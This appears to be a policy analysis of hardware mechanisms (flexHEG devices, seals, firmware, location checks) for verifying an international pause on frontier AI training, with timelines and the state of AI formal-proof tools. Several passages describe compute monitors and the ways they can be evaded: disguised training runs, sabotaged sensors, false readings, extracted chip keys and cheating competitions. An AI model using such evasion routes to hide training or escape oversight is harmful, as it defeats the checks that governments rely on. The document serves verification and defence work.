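American officials talked mostly about winning. On 16 November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule was meant to stop Chinese developers from remotely using data centres in those countries. The bureau called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology".

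At a Senate hearing on chip smuggling on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also described technology that Nvidia had deployed to help detect smuggled chips, so the company's objection to kill switches evidently doesn't extend to all monitoring.

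The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, took a different view of AI development. Hendrix quotes her as saying, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and promising to fight for this in the next Congress. But she also wanted to keep American AI technology away from the Chinese military. American politicians can therefore support limits at home without supporting a joint pause with China.

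Speeches to voters and senators are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private negotiations. But if American leaders mean what they say about winning, their W is probably well above 1.5, and they would keep to an agreement only if detection were very fast or they feared catastrophe much more. Export controls may also make it easier for China to leave an agreement. The harder it is for Chinese companies to buy or rent American chips, the more reason China has to build its own factories, which could later make chips without the devices.

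## How soon could the hardware be in place?

FlexHEG devices built into AI chips would probably take four to eight years to cover frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers start work. As of December 2026, no manufacturer has publicly said it has started. Simpler measures could arrive in one to four years, but they would mostly help inspectors catch cheating and would do less to prevent it.

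### Where the four to eight years come from

Petrie and Aarne estimate how soon the hardware could be in place by adding two periods. The first, which they roughly estimate at 1 to 4 years, is the time manufacturers would need to include the devices in all leading accelerator designs. Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, but Petrie and Aarne cite sources who say a major change takes about three years from design to rollout.

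The second period begins when the new chips go on sale and ends when the older ones are no longer useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this will take 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is therefore 3.7 to 7.9 years.

The second figure comes from sales data. Companies buy so many new chips that the old ones soon supply only a small share of total computing power, even if they still work. Epoch AI found that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, a generation of chips tends to supply less than half of the total about four years after its introduction. Petrie and Aarne start counting later, from the launch of the generation that replaces it.

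A simple calculation gives almost the same range. Suppose every chip sold after the launch has a device and nobody retires an old chip. If total computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, the old chips' share of it after t years is 1/2.3ᵗ, which is about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years.

Manufacturers keep selling old designs for a while after launching a new one, but the changeover can be quick. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 during 2025. By the end of that year, one Blackwell model, the B300, accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling.

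More recent data is slightly more favourable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, the second period would shrink to between 2.5 and 3.5 years.

However, the estimate requires changes to every leading design, not only Nvidia's. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts their computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's figure. If Nvidia added the devices and Google didn't, a developer could do forbidden training on TPUs. An agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips. The slowest manufacturer therefore determines when the first period ends.

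### How a pause could lengthen the wait

Petrie and Aarne warn that the second period would be longer if computing power grew more slowly. They doubt that growth can continue at the same pace after 2030, because AI chips would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

A pause could also slow growth. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, and a cap on training would remove some of that demand. They would still want chips to run existing models, so sales probably wouldn't collapse. But even a moderate slowdown makes a large difference, as the same simple calculation shows:

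| Yearly growth in total computing power | Time until old chips supply 10% | Time until old chips supply 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 times** | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| **2.3 times** | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| **1.5 times** | 5.7 years | 7.9 years |
| **1.2 times** | 12.6 years | 17.7 years |

The last row is too pessimistic, because owners would retire many of the old chips within 12 years. The third row is more plausible, and it would extend the whole estimate to about 7 to 12 years. Growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in volume.

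Selling new chips faster wouldn't prevent old ones from being used to violate a pause. Old chips normally stop being useful for frontier training because each new model needs more computation than the last. Under a fixed cap, however, the computation needed to break the agreement stays the same, so a hidden stock of H100s that could break it today could still do so in 2034.

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is therefore best read as how long flexHEG would take to catch up with an AI race that hasn't been paused. To enforce a pause, states would also have to find and monitor the chips without flexHEG, however small their share.

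This makes the first period especially important, because manufacturers would keep selling unequipped chips while they changed their designs. If total computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, the unequipped stock would be 2.5 times its present size after one year and 39 times after four. Growth may well slow before then, but saving a year in design would still leave inspectors with many fewer unequipped chips to check.

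### Quicker routes

States could avoid much of this wait by adding something to chips that already exist. The table gives Petrie and Aarne's estimates, with dates that assume work begins in December 2026:

| Route | Time needed | Possible dates | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seals and cameras on existing servers** | 1–3 years | December 2027 to December 2029 | Evidence of tampering |
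| **Firmware update or replacement network card** | 2–4 years, if integration is straightforward | December 2028 to December 2030 | Checks on what chips compute, and some control over it |
| **Devices built into new chips** | 3.7–7.9 years | August 2030 to late 2034 | The strongest checks and the most control |

Seals and cameras could be in place first because they already exist. Petrie and Aarne think adapting them to AI servers would take only 2 to 10 person-years, mostly to test the seals against skilled attackers and work out how to handle repairs.

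A firmware update would be the easiest change to distribute. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that manage the chip and its security. Some could run a guarantee device's checks, but Nvidia would have to sign the code.

Other companies could make a replacement network card, but the data centre's operator would have to install it. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one network card for each of its 72 accelerators, so a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in these racks would need 100,000 new cards. If technicians replaced 1,000 a day, the work would take 100 days.

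Petrie and Aarne also consider the plug-in module that manages each server. Operators can replace it without changing the rest of the machine, and it already has access to readings such as power use. But the accelerator's data doesn't pass through it, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. The module would be a reasonable choice if chipmakers and cloud companies gave little help, but less secure than a network card.

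The estimate of 2 to 4 years depends on how well the new parts work with current accelerators. If they work badly, Petrie and Aarne say that deployment would have to wait for manufacturers to build the devices in, and the longer estimate would apply. Nobody will know how well the parts work until engineers have tried them on real frontier systems.

Petrie and Aarne's development plan also covers only tamper-evident enclosures. They suggest that developing an enclosure able to withstand a state's open attack could be a separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research, but they don't say how long it would take. So the quicker routes could support verification by about 2030, but there is no comparable date for hardware that could keep a state in a pause it had decided to leave.

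### The 2027 target

In the ARIA study, Petrie and Aarne set a much earlier target, listing deployment by 2027 among their design goals. The latest version of their volume still includes that goal. They wanted the devices to be ready for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030, because developers may keep using those buildings and chips well after 2030.

The target was ambitious by the study's own estimates. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the study's date, devices built into new chips would have covered frontier development no earlier than the end of 2028. A firmware update or a new network card could have been ready between April 2027 and April 2029. Only the fastest outcome for the update or card would have met the target, and only if a well-funded project had begun at once.

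No project on that scale has produced a finished device, so large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks infeasible. Meanwhile, companies are filling new data centres with chips that lack these guarantees, and every large site they complete before the devices are ready will need either a retrofit or inspectors.

### What engineers have built so far

Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that is the closest thing to a flexHEG device. It is an add-on that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside the chip. The prototype tests one of the guarantee processor's sources of information, but it has no secure enclosure and no means of blocking forbidden work.

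Newer experiments have used an outside sensor to detect forbidden training. Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in the cable it surrounds, around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of activity, during which the GPU sat idle, trained models or ran them. A monitor trained only on permitted work then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways.

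Kimpson's monitor is a working prototype that doesn't require redesigning chips. But an operator could sabotage it, as described earlier, and it can't count FLOP or stop a run.

Cryptographers are working on a method that would need even less trust in the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular response. The company first commits to a model, which fixes the model's identity without publishing the model. It then attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be one of the tools for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

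FlashProve could show that a data centre's declared answers came from an approved model. It couldn't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to rule out secret training.

Much of the newest work also focuses on running models. Lui sees growing interest in this approach and lists Amodo among the groups with recent technical results. A plan called AI 2040 proposes developing this approach first and verified training later, so tools for a complete halt to training may be ready before tools for a cap on training.

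Chipmakers' own contribution is confidential computing, which protects data during processing and provides some of the attestation that flexHEG needs. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early version still worked only within a single server, and frontier training requires many servers working together.

That version of Nvidia's confidential computing could hinder a retrofit. An outside guarantee processor would need to read the accelerator's memory, and Nvidia's feature blocked other companies' devices from doing so. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia might have to change this anyway to make the feature work efficiently across servers.

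None of these tools is a deployed system for verifying a pause, but David (in Somerville) argues that developing them further would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

### How much money and how many people?

Petrie and Aarne think an independent project could develop a working flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its main parts are:

- 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure;
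- 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards;
- about 24 for software that describes and checks each step of a job;
- 4 for basic automated rules, and at least 10 more for sophisticated ones.

This adds up to between roughly 40 and 90 person-years, before anyone combines the parts and tests them in a data centre.

This is very cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the price of one rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million, so the low end of the budget would buy about three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, has supported early flexHEG research. Such grants can pay for prototypes, but they can't oblige a chipmaker to use the results.

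Skilled people may be harder to find than money. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes "a small group of engineers" working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

Fifty people could in principle do 90 person-years of work in less than two years, but many of them are working on other methods, and flexHEG needs chip designers and hardware-security specialists as well as programmers. Each part also depends on earlier ones. For example, a record of a chip's work is only trustworthy if the guarantee processor is, and that processor needs a secure enclosure.

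Neighbouring fields could supply more people. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on AI verification in May. Its subjects ranged from confidential computing and formal verification to analogue sensors. The turnout suggests that the field could grow quickly if somebody paid for it, although attending a workshop is a much smaller commitment than joining a project.

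### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is closer to everyday use than any of these methods because the chip has to do much less. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

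A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, since the network may have been busy. An owner who extracted the chip's private key could also answer from another machine. But chips can already sign messages, so most of the scheme can be implemented in software.

The Chip Security Act, which is still before Congress, would require exporters to help detect diverted chips. Periodic inspections could satisfy this requirement, so a manufacturer might comply without changing its chips.

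The Act would not require a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure or a count of operations. It also concerns exports, so it would give China no evidence about chips that American companies use at home. A treaty's inspectors could still use location checks to keep a register of chips up to date and notice when any went missing.

Passing the Act would therefore not start the development timeline for flexHEG, but it might help indirectly if manufacturers complied by improving their chips' secure identity functions.

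### The employees' letter

The strongest public demand for better tools has come from staff at AI companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement on 28 July. The first signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is for the ability to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to use that ability can all sign it. IFP notes that the request is general enough to cover many policies, and that the letter doesn't justify its main claims in detail.

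IFP examined those three claims separately. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, though it considers the timing uncertain. It found it harder to measure whether automation would pose serious risks and whether building the option to slow down is a good response. It still concluded that the risks were serious enough to justify preparing now.

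IFP's version of pacing is much milder than a pause. Once AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. This shift would give provable-safety researchers more resources but perhaps no more time, since capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

Even this milder policy needs verification if it is to cover several countries. IFP warns that, without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Those who want a pause and those who want to avoid one therefore both have reasons to fund the same research.

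### A proposed verification consortium

IFP's main proposal for that research is an AI Verification Consortium. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead it jointly with industry. IFP says no organisation currently has the job of making sure these technologies are ready if governments need them soon.

The consortium would first decide what it wanted to verify and by when. It would then make grants and give engineers access to AI hardware that they could take apart and try to break. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than most university laboratories can afford. IFP thinks that philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but that government leadership may be needed to get the leading AI companies to work together.

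Some of the money would go to prizes, including small ones for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying what a chip is computing from its power use or producing cryptographic proofs more quickly. A larger competition would simulate a treaty. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated.

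This would address a weakness in the existing experiments, where researchers mostly test their monitors against their own attempts to cheat. The clusters would also be large enough for teams to practise hiding and finding a run at the low cap in MIRI's draft. At the power use given earlier, one megawatt would supply about 750 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at half their peak speed. Hiding a run in a frontier data centre with 100,000 chips would be a different problem, however.

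The consortium would also coordinate building a pilot data centre with all the parts working together, and intelligence agencies would help test its defences. IFP wants two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to run their own programmes in parallel. It cites Project Vela, the American programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

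The plan is sensible, but it is still a proposal. Its first step is to agree on what to build, and IFP says that most of the promising technologies do not yet have working prototypes. Even if the consortium started tomorrow, a successful pilot would only show manufacturers and data-centre operators what they could install, and the hardware would still have to be installed in the rest of the world's data centres.

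### Has any manufacturer started?

There is no public sign that a manufacturer has begun adding flexHEG devices to a leading accelerator. Confidential computing and location checks share some components with flexHEG, but neither verifies that a training run stays under a cap. IFP considers verification technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop it alone. A chipmaker could be developing a flexHEG device in secret, but secrecy would make little sense because the device depends on rivals inspecting its design.

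Nvidia also has little reason to build these guarantees into its chips voluntarily. The company publicly opposes kill switches, and a pause could reduce its sales. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing AI development at a conference in September 2026, saying, "Run as fast as you can."

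Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant enclosures commercially to protect AI models from theft. This could save time later, even if engineers had to adapt the enclosures for a treaty. The guarantee processor has no such obvious market, so its development probably depends on a government requiring it or a large customer asking for it.

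## Could the hardware be ready before verified AI?

If someone funds it soon, hardware that helps inspectors catch secret cheating will probably be ready before anyone can guarantee how a general-purpose AI system will affect the world. Hardware that could force a state to stay in a pause may not be ready by then. Even hardware that is ready before verified AI could come too late, because a pause has to begin before developers build the AI it is meant to prevent.

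### Two finish lines

"Hardware" and "verified AI" can each mean something modest or something very ambitious. The hardware dates in this table assume that work starts in December 2026:

| Version | What it would do | Possible date |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware: seals and cameras** | Help inspectors find tampering on existing servers | December 2027 to December 2029 |
| **Hardware: new firmware or network cards** | Check what existing chips compute, with some control over it | December 2028 to December 2030 |
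| **Hardware: devices built into chips** | Give the strongest checks on nearly all frontier computing | August 2030 to late 2034 |
| **Hardware: enclosures that withstand a state** | Disable the chips even if a state attacks them openly | No estimate |
| **Verified AI: a program** | Meet a written specification, with a proof | Already possible for short programs |
| **Verified AI: a system for one well-understood job** | Screen DNA orders against a fixed list, for example | No estimate, but plausibly an early success |
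| **Verified AI: a general-purpose system** | Act in the real world with a guarantee of safety | 2028 to 2040 |

The last date is the range of 3 to 15 years from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted from 2025.

Two states that accept inspectors could probably maintain a pause using the firmware or network cards. Given these dates, that hardware has a good chance of being ready before a guarantee for general-purpose AI. The timing is closer for devices built into chips. If every date in both ranges were equally likely, the devices would come first about 60% of the time, and each year that manufacturers delayed starting would lower that chance by about eight percentage points. The 60% deserves little weight, since the range for verified AI is a guess and no manufacturer has announced a start, but the calculation does show how much a late start could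 matter.

The goal of verified AI could also change. In a talk in November 2025, Tegmark proposed that developers never deploy their most powerful neural networks, only the proven software that the networks help to write. Developers would then need to prove properties of programs, which is much easier than proving properties of a neural network.

Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as software. If so, a strict cap on training would slow his plan, because it would rule out the models best able to do this.

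### How good AI has become at proofs

Tegmark calls this kind of programming "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and the AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. He gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a checker that does much of the proving automatically, and a tool called Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean, the proof's author usually has to supply more of the steps.

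The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The team gave nine language models five attempts on most tasks and showed them the error messages after each failure. They counted a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean.

Tegmark also said that AI's success at an easier task, proving that an existing program is correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Those figures compare one model in 2024 with the combined results of several in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, so progress was still fast.

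Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues also checked a sample of the successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the AI had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

Results have improved a lot since then. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs its own code using the verifier's feedback. It verified 92.7% of the 782 programs in the set that Tegmark's 68% and 96% figures come from.

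*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EasyProver. Copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 model break a proof into parts and pass them to further copies, with more than 300 working on the hardest proofs. EasyProver produced Lean-checked proofs for all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and for 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition.

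EasyProver also settled all 189 tasks in a set of small Lean programs, of which the nine models of 2025 had together solved only 25%. The results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier models also had to write the programs, and EasyProver could settle a task by disproving the statement. Even so, few of the older benchmarks are still hard enough to measure progress.

Realistic software is still harder. Ganguly and colleagues created tougher tasks from Rust programs, which keep details of real computers such as numbers that can grow too large for the space reserved for them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

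*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects with many connected parts. For each of the 43 projects, an agent had to write the code and prove that it met every specification, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. The agents struggled most with properties that depended on several parts, because they tried to prove each property separately instead of proving intermediate results they could reuse.

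### What a better prover leaves unsolved

All of these systems prove statements that somebody else has chosen. Ganguly and colleagues lock the statement before the search begins, so that the AI can't weaken it to make the proof easier. In guaranteed safe AI, the statement comes from the world model and the safety specification, and progress on those has been much slower.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification forbidding an AI system from ever harming anyone requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theorists have proposed some, but neither concept is easy to formalise in general. The world model also has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification.

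Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers should assume conditions will change after the tests, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. The more an AI system changes the world, the sooner the world model behind its guarantee may go out of date.

Their bound on real-world safety, (1 − ε)ⁿ, helps show the limits of a better prover. A better prover can extend the proof to more steps, n, but only a better world model can reduce ε, the chance that the model is wrong at each step. With an ε of one in a thousand, extending the proof from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would cut the bound from 37% to less than 0.01%, which gives almost no assurance that the system would be safe over that period.

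Provers can find some mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, and this exposed several errors the researchers had missed in their reviews. But this method only works for specifications that contradict themselves, not for ones that leave something out.

AI systems could also help people write world models and specifications, but the evidence for this is weaker. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI is easy to train in both fields because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up in the same way.

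METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on some work of this other kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test of an AI system is fairly similar to writing a safety specification, since both require deciding what could go wrong and how to recognise it. AI might improve at this quickly, but it is starting from a much lower level than in proof.

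### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA's change of direction also affected the purpose of its Safeguarded AI programme. According to the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, the original aim was partly to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify its safety. ARIA now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and is concentrating on making society more resilient.

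ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but progress at the frontier proved this wrong. A gatekeeper is much less useful when people can get the same abilities without it. A pause should prevent this outcome, which happened to a programme run by some of the people who proposed the hardware.

The change moved £18 million from specialised AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme probably would not have found a suitable team for the cancelled work. He thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable, because he expected ordinary AI progress to soon provide many of the same abilities. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for guaranteed AI in physical systems.

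The programme now has £59 million and a new director, Nora Ammann. It is spending £22 million of it on eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

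These are useful goals, but all of them are much closer to verified software than to a guarantee for general-purpose AI. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier, and it is funding tools that help people write and audit them. If the programme succeeds, the last stage of guaranteed safe AI would be easier to attempt, but others would have to complete it.

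### Why the hardware might come first

A guarantee processor needs a much simpler specification than an AI system does, because engineers can define signatures, times and counts exactly without agreeing on what harm means. Most of the processor's "world model" describes the chip's own logic, which the engineers wrote.

Many of the components also exist in some form, including programmable network cards, secure signing keys and the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and colleagues expect model security and American export controls to drive further development before any treaty does. They are "confident" that some version of flexHEG is feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

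The firmware is probably small enough to verify. According to ARIA's thesis, the verified components in DARPA's HACMS project, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Engineers did this roughly a decade ago, without today's AI provers.

The remaining work on a basic device is mostly familiar engineering, while a guarantee for general-purpose AI depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. The hardware has the same problem as verified AI only where it also depends on an incomplete description of the physical world, as a proof that an enclosure is secure would.

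### What AI can't speed up

Faster proofs would not speed up chip manufacturing. Even if AI eliminated the time needed to design the devices and put them into production, Petrie and Aarne's estimate would still include 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier. If the process started in December 2026, the devices would come to cover frontier development sometime between August 2029 and late 2030. AI could cut at most four years from the original estimate.

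Diplomacy is also slow. States would have to agree on the rules, choose who signs them and let each other inspect factories. They could negotiate while engineers worked, but chipmakers would probably wait for the result, so a year's delay in the talks could easily delay the hardware by a year.

Retrofits avoid some of these problems. AI could help write and verify a firmware update for existing chips, although the chipmaker would still have to sign it. Retrofits are therefore a better option than devices built into chips for anyone who expects very fast AI progress.

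Verified AI has slow parts too, such as the laboratory experiments behind a model of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide what level of risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation, which faster computers won't speed up. The hardware is therefore much more likely to be ready first if the guarantee has to cover an AI system's effects on the real world than if Tegmark is right that verified software is enough.

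### Using AI provers to build the device

AI provers could help the hardware catch up. Engineers could ask them to write the guarantee processor's firmware and prove statements such as these:

- The device installs new rules only if enough different parties have signed them.
- The version number of the rules never goes down.
- No new job starts after the operating licence expires, unless the fallback rules allow it.
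- The total that the device reports is never lower than the number of operations it has recorded.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. A 64-bit counter, a common size on modern processors, can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would reach this limit in about five hours. If the programmer hadn't planned for it, the counter would return to zero, and a huge training run could appear tiny. A proof would rule out this error. Ganguly and colleagues' harder tasks include many problems of this type.

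Proofs would also help rival states trust the firmware, because each state could run the same proof checker on it. A backdoor would have to be something the specification fails to rule out, and the specification for a guarantee processor could be short enough for people to read closely.

ARIA lists processors, chip designs and firmware among the things its tools might help verify. It doesn't name guarantee processors, but the tools should apply to them too.

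The results from Vero are a reason for caution, because agents had particular trouble with the consistency of protocols, the rules by which separate parts of a system communicate. FlexHEG depends on such protocols to combine records from thousands of chips and to pass on updates. Specialists would probably have to guide the AI through this part for now. Attackers will also be able to use AI to search the finished device for flaws that the proofs don't cover.

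A cap on training need not interrupt this work. Ganguly and colleagues used an existing model without further training, so a similar system could keep writing proofs during a pause.

### How far could AI advance in the meantime?

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks have reached up to 27 hours and are doubling about every 3.6 months.

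If this continued, there would be about 12 doublings in 3.7 years and 26 in 7.9 years, the low and high ends of the estimate for devices built into chips. Twelve doublings would turn 27 hours into about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work, and 26 would turn it into about 900,000 years of full-time work.

The last figure is a good reason to treat the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has a task that long to test a model on, and the trend would need years of further growth in spending, chips and electricity. The rate has also changed before. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If the doubling time returned to seven months, there would be only 6 to 14 doublings over the same periods.

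Even short-term forecasts are difficult. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

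*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size in the horizons amounts to only about four months of progress. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

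A more serious objection is that test results may not carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. If that gap stayed constant, real work would be about a year and a half behind the trend. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the doubling time for real work may also be longer.

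A time horizon also isn't a measure of danger, or of progress on world models and specifications.

The illustration is still useful for judging the hardware. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow more than 60-fold before devices built into chips could cover the frontier on the fastest schedule. AI dangerous enough to justify a pause could easily arrive in that time. The devices might therefore be ready before verified AI but too late for the start of the pause, although they could later take over some of the inspectors' work.

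Fast AI progress would bring better provers, and perhaps better world models, but would do little to speed up chip replacement or treaties. The hardware is therefore most likely to fall behind verified AI when progress is fast, which is also when people would most want a pause. An early pause enforced by inspectors would help, because it would slow AI progress while engineers built the devices.

Verified software is already arriving, and on recent trends dangerous AI could come before any of the built-in devices. The other outcomes in this table depend more on decisions that governments and chipmakers haven't yet made:

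| What comes first | What would make this likely | What follows for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Seals, sensors and retrofitted devices** | Someone funds them soon, and general guarantees take until the 2030s | States that accept inspectors can check a training cap while research on proofs continues, but a state can still leave openly |
| **Devices built into chips** | Manufacturers start soon, and AI progress slows by itself or because of an earlier pause | The cap becomes harder to break, and states can permit new systems one by one as researchers prove them safe |
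| **Verified software, but no guarantee for general-purpose AI** | Provers keep improving faster than world models and specifications | Developers get safer tools and better firmware for the devices, but powerful neural networks still need a pause |
| **A guarantee for general-purpose AI** | Researchers make unexpectedly fast progress on world models and specifications | Developers with a proof can stop waiting, but states still need a way to prevent others from running unproven systems |
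| **Dangerous AI with no guarantee** | Recent trends continue, and work on the hardware starts late | States have to begin the pause by finding, guarding and perhaps switching off existing chips |
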